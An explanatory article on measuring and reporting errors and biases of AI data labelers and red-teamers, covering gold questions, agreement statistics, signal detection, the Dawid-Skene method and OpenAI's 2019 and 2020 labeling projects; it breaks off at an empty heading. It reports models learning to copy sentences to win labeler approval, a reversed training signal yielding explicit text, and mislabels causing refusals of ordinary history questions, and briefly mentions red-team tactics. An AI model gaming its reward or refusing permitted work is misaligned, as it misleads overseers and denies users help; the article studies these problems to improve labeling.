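# Telling Data Labelers and Red-Teamers About Their Own Errors and Biases

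## How labelers' work is collected and judged

Data labelers are paid to attach judgments to text, images or other material, which developers use to train or test AI models. Developers also pay red-teamers to try to make a model behave badly, so that they can find and fix the fault. The requester, usually an AI lab or a labeling company but sometimes a single researcher, commissions the work and decides what counts as correct. Most requesters check at least some of the answers, and these checks produce a record of how often a person errs and in which direction. The requester can show the person all, part or none of that record. This choice affects the quality of the labels and also the labeler, whose next task may depend on the record.

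### Who does the work, and what they make

Crowdworkers take small tasks at a posted price from online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Labeling companies such as Scale AI and iMerit run their own workforces and sell the labels to AI labs. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer by the campaign group Privacy International, distinguishes the large general workforce from a smaller group of subject experts, such as doctors who label medical data and lawyers who label legal answers. Labs' own researchers also label, often to try out a task before anyone else sees it or to write the answer key.

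Some labelers work much more closely with the requester than others. Privacy International, citing a 2023 investigation by The Verge, reports that workers in Kenya did not know that Scale AI owned Remotasks, the platform they worked on, and that some did not know what their labels were for. Labelers in that position have little beyond the written instructions to go on when a case is unclear.

The simplest thing a labeler produces is a category label, such as "safe" or "unsafe" for a reply. In a preference comparison, the labeler reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, often on a scale that also records how much better it is. Labelers also write example answers for a model to imitate. Red-teamers produce attack attempts, usually whole conversations in which they try to get harmful output from a model.

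Errors are much easier to identify in some kinds of labeling work than in others. Lambert's textbook on training models from human judgments, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the preferred reply need not be correct, only better than the alternative on screen. A written answer or an attack has no single right version, so somebody has to read it and form an opinion.

By 2026, some of the paid labeling work had moved to professionals. Mercor, which hires experts to grade AI output, told Fortune (2026) that it had taken on 30,000 contractors in the previous year, 80% of them in the United States. They use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as writing a financial memo or a legal brief, on projects that last weeks or months.

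AI models now do some of the labeling. Lambert reports that many teams new to this kind of training use AI feedback instead of human data, and that nobody outside the leading labs knows how much of each goes into the newest models. One obvious reason to use AI is cost. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) extracted facts about labeling practice from scientific papers, first by hand and then with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hand-labeled set of 41 papers cost about €6,300 in staff time, while the model's set of 1,603 papers cost €8,300. Gemini matched the researchers' settled answers on 79.9% of items, about as often as two humans working separately matched each other (79.2%). It matched individual humans' first answers less often, on 74.8% of items.

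### The path of one safety label

Suppose a lab's guideline classes any reply with offensive language as unsafe. A user asks which slurs appeared in wartime propaganda, and the model quotes several while explaining them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a case much like this as an example of an ambiguous policy, since a ban on offensive language doesn't specify whether it covers quotation for teaching.

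The labeler decides that it does count and marks the reply unsafe. A reviewer, who checks and scores other workers' labels, may not open the item, because reviewers often see only a sample. If several labelers judged the same reply, the requester merges their answers, most simply by majority vote. The label then goes to the lab in a batch. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The lab and vendor spend the first weeks calibrating, and the lab can expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the late ones.

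The lab can train on the label directly, use it to build a reward model (a second model that scores replies to steer the main model's training), or keep it as part of a test. One mistaken label among thousands hardly matters, but if a labeler marks every quoted slur as harmful, the model learns that pattern and may refuse ordinary history questions. In a test set, the same habit makes a sound model look faulty.

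Anthropic's early red-teaming work shows how labelers' choices are used in training and how much can depend on a few people. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers talk with a model and pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn. They trained a preference model on choices of this kind, then trained an assistant to score well with it. They chose to let each red-teamer decide what "harmful" meant. About 50 people produced some 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of roughly 600 each, so one prolific worker's idea of harm could strongly influence the preference model. Ganguli and colleagues checked that prolific workers were not driving their comparison of different models, but that check does not show which personal habits the preference model learned.

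Collecting several labels per item protects against some labeling errors. If three labelers each err on one yes-or-no item in ten, and err independently, the majority vote is wrong on about three items in a hundred. But voting doesn't correct mistakes that all three make because they misread the guideline in the same way.

### Gold questions, agreement and review

A gold question is an item whose answer the requester has settled beforehand. The requester mixes gold questions into the ordinary work and compares the labeler's answers with the settled ones. Hidden gold questions look like the other items, and the labeler never learns the results for individual questions. After answering a visible gold question, the labeler sees the correct answer and a score.

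For *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset of propaganda, sentiment and emotion labels, one of the researchers labeled about 400 texts as an answer key. The team mixed 100 of them into each round of work, told labelers when they got one wrong, and discarded all labels from anyone who scored below 70%. Because such a key reflects one person's reading of the texts, any bias in it becomes part of the standard for everyone else.

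Attention tests are similar to gold questions but cruder, and are meant to catch people who have stopped reading. In the preference collection for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), they made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase. Labelers worked in groups of 500 who shared a country and a language, and each group had to pass at least 85% of its tests before starting the main work.

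Gold questions cost money to prepare, so requesters also use the agreement rate, which is the share of items on which a labeler gives the same answer as a stated comparison, such as the researchers, a reviewer or the majority. The raw percentage can overstate how well a labeler is working. If 95% of replies are safe, a labeler who marks everything safe without reading will agree with a perfect key 95% of the time, so researchers usually prefer statistics that allow for agreement by chance. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) warn in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that high agreement shows a consistent process, but labelers can be consistently wrong.

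Review is slower. A reviewer reads the work, grades it, and can explain the grade, which makes review the natural method for written answers and attacks. But reviewers also disagree. When Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate how well attacks had succeeded, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the five-point rating to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49. A red-teamer's score under such a system therefore depends a good deal on who reviews the attack.

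It is hard to know how common any of this is. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reviewed 2,667 labeling tasks in research papers from 2018 to 2025. In 90.4% of cases the paper described how the labelers were recruited, but in only 18.7% it stated whether they were trained. Some researchers may have trained labelers without reporting it. Commercial projects publish even less.

### What a wrong answer can mean

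A mismatch with the key establishes that the labeler and the requester gave different answers. The reason could be almost anything.

A labeling error could be random. A tired labeler might click "safe" when they mean "unsafe", then make the opposite mistake an hour later. These slips don't favor either label, so collecting more labels mostly averages them out.

Systematic bias produces errors that lean in the same direction. One labeler may have a high threshold for marking items as harmful, and so repeatedly flag open threats but miss veiled ones. Another may over-flag the speech of one group. Neither is likely to notice, because each judgment looks reasonable on its own.

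Misread instructions produce similar errors but have a simpler cause. Oesterling and colleagues note that many safety datasets pair a user's prompt with a model's reply and ask for a single label. Even when the instructions ask about the reply only, some labelers judge the whole exchange. If a user asks for help with a bomb and the model refuses, these labelers mark a good refusal as unsafe. A one-sentence explanation might fix every error of this kind.

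Labelers can also disagree honestly, even when they have understood the task and paid attention. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to mental health prompts, using a shared rubric. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum. It was lowest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and a third gave weight to cultural context.

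The psychiatrists' differences also had a consistent direction, and on some items the average gap between them reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Scores alone aren't enough to distinguish a principled difference of this kind from systematic bias. Someone has to ask the labeler, or look closely at which features of the items led to the different scores. Majority voting treats all disagreements alike, but Oesterling and colleagues argue that they need different remedies. Misunderstandings call for training, ambiguous wording calls for a better guideline, and a real difference in values calls for a discussion about whose view should count.

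### One measurement, four uses

If a labeler matches the answer key on 82% of gold questions, the requester can correct the data without telling the labeler, by overruling the doubtful answers, sending them to someone else or giving them less weight. It can also teach the labeler by going over the missed items and explaining the guideline. Other options are to tie pay to the score or to remove the labeler.

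Klie and colleagues list retraining, rework, bonuses and removal as ordinary responses to the same test. Of the dataset papers with human labeling they surveyed, 22% reported correcting labels, 13% removing labelers, 8% giving labelers feedback on their work and 4% paying bonuses. Requesters often combine several of these responses. *MultiProSE* used one set of gold questions both to tell people about their mistakes and to decide whose work to discard. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* relied mainly on extra guidance, but also removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks.

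The four uses of the score have conflicting requirements. Teaching requires detail, because labelers have to see which items they got wrong and why. Pay and removal decisions require a test that labelers cannot recognize, but once a requester explains a gold question, the labeler can spot it next time or tell a colleague about it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that this kind of collusion is a known weakness of the method. Silent correction uses a bias estimated from past work to adjust later work, so it assumes that the labeler's habits stay the same. A labeler who hears about the bias may change, perhaps too far. Labelers who know that the score decides next week's work also have a reason to hide doubts that would be useful for teaching them.

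People who show labelers their scores worry about gaming, which means raising the score or the pay without doing the work better. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers reused one template, asking for an insulting term for a particular group that began with a particular letter. This let them finish more paid tasks, but the attacks taught the researchers little. Klie and colleagues warn that bonus targets encourage the same behavior in labelers.

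Labelers have reason to be anxious about their scores. Privacy International describes platforms where performance metrics help determine which tasks workers may claim, and where workers cannot find out how. A screenwriter, writing in Longreads (2026) about their own experience, was hired and dismissed, always abruptly, on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change". When work can end this suddenly, a labeler may read any drop in a score as a warning, even if the requester meant it only as a lesson.

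Conformity is the hardest of the three to see because it looks like improvement. Labelers stop reporting their own judgment and give the answer that probably matches the key or the majority, so agreement rises. If one of the three psychiatrists had learned to match the other two, their ratings would have agreed more, but the developers would have had less evidence that qualified clinicians differ over how an AI model should answer a suicidal user.

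## Measuring one labeler's errors

Requesters usually start with accuracy on gold questions, which is the share of answers that match the key. Suppose the gold questions ask labelers A and B to judge the same 100 replies, 50 harmful and 50 harmless. A catches 35 of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 3 harmless ones. B catches 47 and wrongly flags 15. Both judge 82 replies correctly, for an accuracy of 82%.

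Labeler A misses 30% of the harmful replies and should flag more, while labeler B flags 30% of the harmless ones and should flag less. If the requester sends them only the score, neither can tell which change to make.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A confusion matrix keeps the two kinds of error apart. For each true category, it shows how often the labeler gives each possible label.

| | Labeler marks harmful | Labeler marks harmless |
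|---|---|---|
| A, on 50 harmful replies | 35 (70%) | 15 (30%) |
| A, on 50 harmless replies | 3 (6%) | 47 (94%) |
| B, on 50 harmful replies | 47 (94%) | 3 (6%) |
| B, on 50 harmless replies | 15 (30%) | 35 (70%) |

If there are ten categories of harm, the matrix has ten rows and ten columns, and the requester might see that a labeler often marks threats as harassment.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, offers an explanation for the pattern. It assumes that every reply gives the labeler some impression of harm. Harmless replies give weaker impressions on average, but impressions vary within each group, and the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The labeler flags a reply when the impression passes their threshold. The labeler's sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations.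 A labeler with a high d' can easily tell harmful replies from harmless ones.

To calculate d', the requester converts each percentage into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. A's catch rate of 70% becomes +0.52 and A's false-flag rate of 6% becomes −1.55. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d' of about 2.08. The threshold is minus the average of the two z-scores, or about +0.52. A threshold of zero is the midpoint between the curves, and a positive threshold means the labeler is reluctant to flag. B's z-scores are +1.55 and −0.52, which also give a d' of about 2.08 but a threshold of about −0.52.

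So A and B are equally good at telling harmful from harmless replies, and differ only in their thresholds for flagging a reply. If both moved their thresholds to the midpoint, each would score about 85% on this test. The remaining errors come from limited sensitivity, so telling either labeler to flag more or less would not remove them.

The calculation assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. It fails when somebody catches every harmful item or none, which often happens in short tests, so analysts usually add half an item to each count. A and B tie only because half the replies in the test were harmful. If only 20% were harmful, A would score 89% and B 75% with the same habits.

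### Faulty keys and uneven tests

All of these numbers are calculated as if the key were correct. Torrance (1994), a master's thesis on error rates in classification, points out that comparing junior doctors with a senior one will generally overstate the juniors' errors if the senior doctor is sometimes wrong. The same applies to labelers. If a labeler is right on 90% of yes-or-no items, and the key is wrong on 5%, independently of the labeler's errors, the labeler will match the key on only about 86%. Even a perfect labeler would score 95%. But a labeler who tends to make the same mistakes as the key-writer will score higher than they deserve. When many otherwise reliable people miss the same gold question, the requester should suspect the question.

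Having labelers reconsider their own reasons can reveal errors without an answer key. A label that its own author withdraws is much better evidence of a mistake than a mismatch with somebody else's answer. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four labelers judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and explained each label. They then reviewed their own and each other's explanations. Self-review turned up errors on 188 of the 500 items (37.6%), and peers rejected labels on 258 (51.6%). The researchers had chosen items on which earlier labelers disagreed, so ordinary work would probably contain fewer errors.

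Gold questions also vary in difficulty. A labeler who gets 95% of easy questions right and 65% of hard ones will average 89% on a test where one question in five is hard, and 80% on a test where half are. Two equally skilled labelers could therefore score nine points apart just because they got different questions. Giving everyone the same questions solves this, but makes it easier for labelers to share answers. Assigning questions at random prevents any consistent advantage, though some people will still get harder sets by chance. Item response models, which exam boards use, estimate each question's difficulty along with each person's ability, but this requires many people to answer each question.

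### Agreement with other people

A requester who has no answer key can compare a labeler's answers with other people's. Some requesters use researchers' answers, as OpenAI did for its published agreement figures, and others compare labelers with one another in pairs.

Agreement rates can hide mistakes that labelers share, but they can also make labelers look less accurate than they are. If A and B err independently, they will agree with each other on only about 68% of the 100 gold items, although each matches the key on 82%.

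Comparing labelers in pairs can at least show which one disagrees with the others. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether a text was stigmatizing fell when a new labeler joined in the third round. After correcting for chance, the newcomer's agreement with the two returning labelers was only 0.08 and 0.11. But the newcomer could have been the only one following the guideline as written. Agreement with the majority is a doubtful standard for judging a labeler, particularly on contested safety questions.

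Differences in how often people use a label are even easier to measure. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a project on detecting hate speech, one of six labelers judging TikTok content used the "anti-immigrant" label on 34–37% of items, while the others used it on 16–29%. All six judged the same 200 items in the pilot, so more hostile material doesn't explain the gap. That labeler probably had a lower threshold for using the label, but the gap doesn't show whose threshold was right.

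Cohen's kappa, a common way to correct for chance, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but calculates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled together. Neither measure is designed to show the direction of someone's errors. Labelers A and B both have a kappa of 0.64 against the answer key, so correcting for chance doesn't distinguish them.

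Kappa also depends heavily on how common each category is. Two labelers who are each right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless items, and who err independently, agree on 90.5% of items whatever the mix. If half the items are harmful, their kappa is 0.81. If 5% are harmful, it drops to 0.45, because two people who mostly answer "harmless" would often agree by chance. A requester who compares kappa on a balanced test with kappa on ordinary work could easily conclude that the labelers had become worse, when only the items had changed.

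### Estimating errors without a key

A requester with several labels per item can estimate each person's confusion matrix without knowing any of the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the method for patient records, where several doctors might record different answers and nobody could look up the right one. Toloka's documentation for its *DawidSkene* tool describes how the labeling company's software alternates between two calculations. The whole procedure goes roughly like this:

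1. Guess the answer to each item, for example from the share of labelers who chose each label.
2. Treat the guesses as a provisional key, and use them to fill in every labeler's confusion matrix. An item with an 80% chance of being harmful counts as 0.8 of a harmful item and 0.2 of a harmless one.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer, so that reliable labelers now have more influence.
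4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The recalculation in step 3 can overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two labelers choose category 1 for an item and a third chooses category 2. But the two who chose category 1 do so fairly often even when the right answer is category 2 (40% and 30% of the time), and the third labeler seldom makes mistakes. To get the weight for each category, one multiplies how common it is by the chance that each labeler would respond as they did:

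- Category 1: 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- Category 2: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Category 1 won the vote two to one, but its probability is only 11% (0.00975 out of a total of 0.08655).

The same arithmetic applies when A and B disagree. Suppose 20% of items are harmful, and A marks one harmless while B marks it harmful. The chance that an item is harmful and gets these two labels is 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.94 = 0.0564, and the chance that it is harmless and gets them is 0.80 × 0.94 × 0.30 = 0.2256. The probability of harm is therefore 0.0564 out of 0.282, or 20%, the same as before labeling. The disagreement leaves it unchanged because A often misses harm and B often flags harmless replies. When both flag an item, the probability of harm rises to about 90%, and when neither does, it falls below 1%.

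Labelers with a strong bias can therefore still be very useful to a requester who knows their habits. Passonneau and Carpenter note that someone who is always wrong on a yes-or-no task provides as much information as someone who is always right. A labeler is useless when their answers have nothing to do with the item, such as a person who marks 90% of items as harmful without reading them. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to a task in which crowdworkers chose the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. The model assigned high confidence to most labels, even for words that trained labelers had often disagreed on, and the crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much as labels from trained labelers.

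*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out two of the strong assumptions the method depends on. Each labeler must behave the same way throughout, and among items of the same true category, one labeler's error must not make another's more likely. If a warning changes a labeler's habits, an estimate that mixes earlier and later labels describes neither period well. Hard items undermine the second assumption because they mislead many labelers at once. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) also explains that the method's repeated steps can settle on a poor solution, and that the quality of the result is hard to guarantee.

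Feedback is most dangerous when several labelers misread the guideline in the same way. Suppose the guideline asks labelers to judge only the model's reply, but four of five judge the whole conversation. The method will treat the four as probably right and estimate a high error rate for the fifth, who read the instructions properly. If the requester uses that estimate to correct the fifth labeler, the requester will teach them the mistake. A few carefully checked gold questions would expose the problem.

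### Asking the same question twice

Preference comparisons often have no right answer, so a requester can mix in some items the labeler has already judged and count how often the labeler gives the same answer.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of self-consistency monitoring with expert checks, using a mathematical model and simulations, not a trial with working labelers. In the model, a labeler pays attention to some share of the comparisons and chooses at random on the rest, and the requester wants to estimate that share.

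When a comparison is a close call, checking a labeler's answer against an expert's reveals little about whether the labeler is paying attention. If 60% of attentive labelers would prefer the first reply, and the expert also has a 60% chance of choosing it, then in this model an attentive labeler will agree with the expert 52% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. If both chances were 90%, the attentive labeler would agree 82% of the time and the coin-flipper still 50%, so the two would be much easier to tell apart.

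In three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, most comparisons were close calls. For those datasets, even under optimistic assumptions, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 comparisons per labeler to separate careful labelers from careless ones reasonably well. Liu and colleagues remark that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labeling instead. Repeated items don't require an expert, because each labeler's answers are compared only with their own earlier answers.

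The advantage shrinks if careful people often change their minds. When Liu and colleagues simulated pay schemes, they assumed that an attentive labeler would repeat an answer 99% of the time, and they tested rates as low as 90%. Real preferences can be far less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI replies to their own past queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Consistency was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A requester who applied the 99% assumption to these results would conclude that the participants had been attentive in just over a third of the comparisons, but it seems more likely that many of the choices were close.

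Consistency also depends on the task. When one person relabeled news articles by topic for *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was about 0.80. When labelers identified social influence techniques for *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), alpha between rounds averaged only 0.44, though they agreed with one another even less (about 0.32). The paper adds that perfect self-agreement would rule out any gain in competence. A labeler who learns between rounds should change some answers, so a requester who repeats items before and after a training session may mistake learning for carelessness.

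Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that typical preference labelers are routinely inconsistent. In two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale, they counted a labeler as inconsistent when their ratings of two very similar items differed by at least 15 points. The median labeler was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM, a set of rated conversations with AI models, and on 36.7% in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation, and the labelers did not divide into reliable and unreliable groups.

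The percentages depend partly on how the researchers defined similarity. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs they examined more closely, only 44 involved the same prompt, reply and model. In PluriHarms, all the pairs had different wording. One labeler rated two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues considered the requests equivalent, but labelers on average rated the first about 15 points higher, so perhaps the wording made a real difference. That explanation is less likely for the "Hello" example.

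They also found that using only the more consistent labelers changed the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half rated content about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. But for this analysis, they scored consistency by how widely a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to that person's ratings in general. Someone who carefully separated mild requests from grave ones within a theme could therefore look inconsistent. This is a good reason not to discard "inconsistent" labelers automatically, since doing so may shift the standard of harm as well as reduce noise.

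Self-consistency also misses errors that a labeler repeats. A and B could both repeat every answer and keep their opposite thresholds. Somebody who always picks the reply on the left would get a perfect score too, unless the requester swapped the order the second time. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly point out that repeated questions will never reveal that a labeler always misreads "helpful" as "informative".

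### What twenty items can establish

Every one of these scores is an estimate from a limited number of items. For a simple percentage, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the labeler's long-run accuracy. If p is the observed share of right answers and n the number of items, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 82 right answers out of 100, this gives a range of about 73% to 88%. For 16 out of 20, it gives about 58% to 92%, so that labeler could be one of the best on the project or one of the worst.

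Passonneau and Carpenter complain that researchers rarely report confidence intervals with agreement statistics. Their example interval for 80 right out of 100, 74% to 86%, is a little too narrow; the Wilson formula gives 71% to 87%. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety test, is an exception to their complaint. Its two labelers agreed on whether a prompt was harmful in 94.4% of 500 cases (interval 92.0% to 96.1%), and their kappa was 0.82 (interval 0.75 to 0.88). The team then assigned one labeler to each of the remaining 10,254 prompts.

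If a requester warns everyone who scores below 80% on 20 gold questions, a labeler whose true accuracy is 85% will get a warning 17% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 75% will avoid a warning 41% of the time. If the requester runs this check every week, the better labeler has about an 85% chance of getting at least one undeserved warning within ten weeks. With 100 questions per check, the chance of warning the better labeler falls to about 7%, and the chance of missing the worse one falls to about 15%.

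Detecting which way a labeler errs takes more data, because each half of the confusion matrix uses only part of the test. On the full 100 items, the interval for A's catch rate is 56% to 81% and B's is 84% to 98%, so their habits clearly differ. On a test with 10 harmful items, A might catch 7 and B 9. The intervals would then be 40% to 89% and 60% to 98%, and would overlap too much to tell either labeler that they flag too little or too much.

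The same limit applies to repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to estimate individual consistency. That may be enough to spot someone who answers at random, but the range around a score of 80% would be more than 30 points wide. In their costing example, each labeler judges 2,000 items, so repeating 5% would give 100 repeats, a much better basis for telling someone they are inconsistent.

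After 20 items, a requester can still tell a labeler which answers differed from the key and explain why. Unlike a warning that the labeler's work is below standard, this feedback doesn't depend on a precise estimate of their accuracy.

### Improvement without help

People who get a warning after a bad score will usually do better next time, even if the warning has no effect. This is regression to the mean. A very low score is usually partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat in full.

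If 1,000 labelers all have a true accuracy of exactly 82%, about 285 of them will score below 80% on a 20-question test, with an average of 71%. Suppose the requester warns them and tests them again, and this time they average 82%. Their true accuracy hasn't changed, but the warning will appear to have added 11 points. About 275 other labelers will score at least 90% on the first test, with an average of 92%, and they will also average 82% on a second test. If the requester praised them between tests, it might wrongly conclude that praise made them careless.

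Labelers do differ in skill, so chance explains only part of the gap between a low score and the average. The best guess at someone's true accuracy lies between their score and the group average, and it gets closer to the score as the test gets longer. Suppose true accuracies average 82%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. For a labeler who scores 65%, the best guess is about 78% if the test had 20 questions and about 71% if it had 100.

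Regression to the mean also affects projects that relabel their most disputed items. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rated how subjective texts were, then rated 250 of them again, including texts on which they had differed by more than 50 points. Their ratings changed most where they had originally disagreed most, and the correlation between their ratings rose sharply, to 0.68. Better judgment may explain some of the increase. But large disagreements often involve at least one unusual rating, and a new rating of the same text would tend to be less extreme even if neither person had learned anything.

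A requester who wants to know whether warnings work needs a comparison group. It can warn a random half of the low scorers and then give both halves the same kind of test. Both halves will regress to the mean by about the same amount, so the difference between their scores estimates the warning's effect. If withholding warnings is unacceptable, the requester can at least use one set of gold questions to decide whom to warn, then measure those labelers' starting accuracy on a fresh set before warning them. This removes most of the bias from selecting people who scored low by chance, but not the effect of practice between the starting measurement and the final test.

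## What AI labs and labeling companies tell their workers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives one of the fullest published accounts of how an AI lab dealt with its labelers. In an earlier OpenAI project, models had learned to write summaries that labelers rated highly but researchers thought were fairly poor. The paper describes how OpenAI tried to bring the two groups' judgments closer together in a project on summarizing Reddit posts.

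### Feedback in the 2020 project

OpenAI's researchers first compared many pairs of summaries themselves and hired a few labelers to do the same. They discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. New labelers came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. Some items were visible gold questions, where labelers found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

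The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, but gave no firm rules for trading one off against another. According to the instructions, labelers would learn to make these tradeoffs "through practice and feedback on our website".

In the main phase, most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10–20% of each person's items came from a pool that others also judged. The researchers used the pool to calculate agreement rates, which they considered a crude measure of quality, and to show labelers where they had disagreed. This is weaker information than labelers got in training, because a labeler who learns that a colleague chose the other summary still doesn't know which of them was right.

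OpenAI's labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and researchers occasionally discussed disagreements with them on one-on-one video calls. The labeling website also let them explain a decision or object to a question. OpenAI paid by the hour, not by the comparison, so stopping to ask a question didn't directly cost labelers money. But it fired the lowest performers, so admitting doubts could still feel risky.

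The researchers used some of the measurements without involving the labelers. They occasionally judged the same comparisons as the labelers, then estimated the confidence level at which each labeler's choices would match their own 80% of the time. When choosing between reward models, they tested the models only on labels where the labeler's confidence was above that level.

### How often labelers and researchers agreed

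The main agreement figures come from comparisons between summaries by one model, where the researchers had done the most labeling. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (standard error 4 points), so the difference could easily be chance. Random choices would have agreed 50% of the time. Over the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time on average, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

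A labeler who learns that they disagreed with the researchers on 27% of items would probably take it as a bad result, even though the researchers disagreed with one another just as often.

Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. The 73% figure covers different comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues don't report how often researchers agreed on the discussed ones beforehand, so the gap may not be entirely due to discussion. But researchers agreed only about 80% of the time on the easiest type of comparison, so an easier mix of items probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Discussion might have helped them notice things they had missed, or one researcher might have given way to another.

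Stiennon and colleagues also tried to improve the reward model by leaving out some of the labels. Excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help, and excluding labels that workers had been less confident about made the model worse. This may be because OpenAI had already fired the weakest labelers, and because discarding labels leaves less data to train on. Still, the result suggests that a labeler with somewhat low agreement can produce useful labels, and that a requester should check whether that is so before removing them. Taking the most common answer from three labelers, which requires no feedback, raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

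The team worried that labelers' standards might drift over the months, so most batches included comparisons between the original human summaries and summaries by an early model. Labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant. This is some evidence that the feedback didn't push the whole workforce in one direction, although the check would miss labelers who moved in opposite directions.

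### Hidden tests in the 2019 project

The earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), instead left quality control to Scale AI. OpenAI supplied short instructions and about 100 example comparisons, and Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers. Items on which several of them agreed became hidden gold questions for a larger group of freelancers. Scale tracked its confidence in each freelancer, adjusted the number of test questions accordingly, and removed those who did badly.

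None of these steps involved showing a freelancer the right answer. The test also measured agreement with Scale's trusted labelers, who could have misunderstood what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's researchers supplied a small number of gold answers, but Scale used them only some of the time. Scale did not show customers these details, so a typical customer would not have noticed problems with the tests.

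Labelers in 2019 chose the best of four options, so random answers would have agreed 25% of the time. To compare the two projects, one can roughly correct for chance agreement by using the formula for Cohen's kappa with the agreement rate expected from random clicking.

| Who is compared, on Reddit summaries | Agreement | By chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: researcher and labeler | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
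| 2019: two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| 2020: researcher and labeler | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| 2020: two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, which suggests that the task had not become much clearer. But agreement between researchers and labelers improved greatly. The 2019 figure for that agreement is unclear, because the paper's main text puts it at 46%, which the appendix gives as the agreement between pairs of labelers. Even 46% would be only 0.28 after correction.

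Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the feedback, because OpenAI changed many things at once and no group of labelers went through the 2020 process without the feedback. OpenAI also built its own website, selected and trained its own labelers, and sent them large batches instead of demanding very fast answers. It left out comparisons where either person had no preference, which would raise the 2020 figure.

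The 2019 project shows what can happen when researchers and labelers have little contact. Some labelers quickly checked a summary's accuracy by seeing whether it copied sentences from the original. The instructions didn't tell them to mark copying down. OpenAI's models learned to copy whole sentences, and Ziegler and colleagues think this shortcut may be part of the reason. A few conversations with labelers might have revealed the shortcut much earlier.

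Labelers also had no quick way to tell the researchers that something had gone wrong. In another part of the project, a bug reversed the training signal, so the model learned to produce the text that labelers rated lowest. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run, much as workers can stop Toyota's assembly lines.

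### A right of reply, and a hiring test

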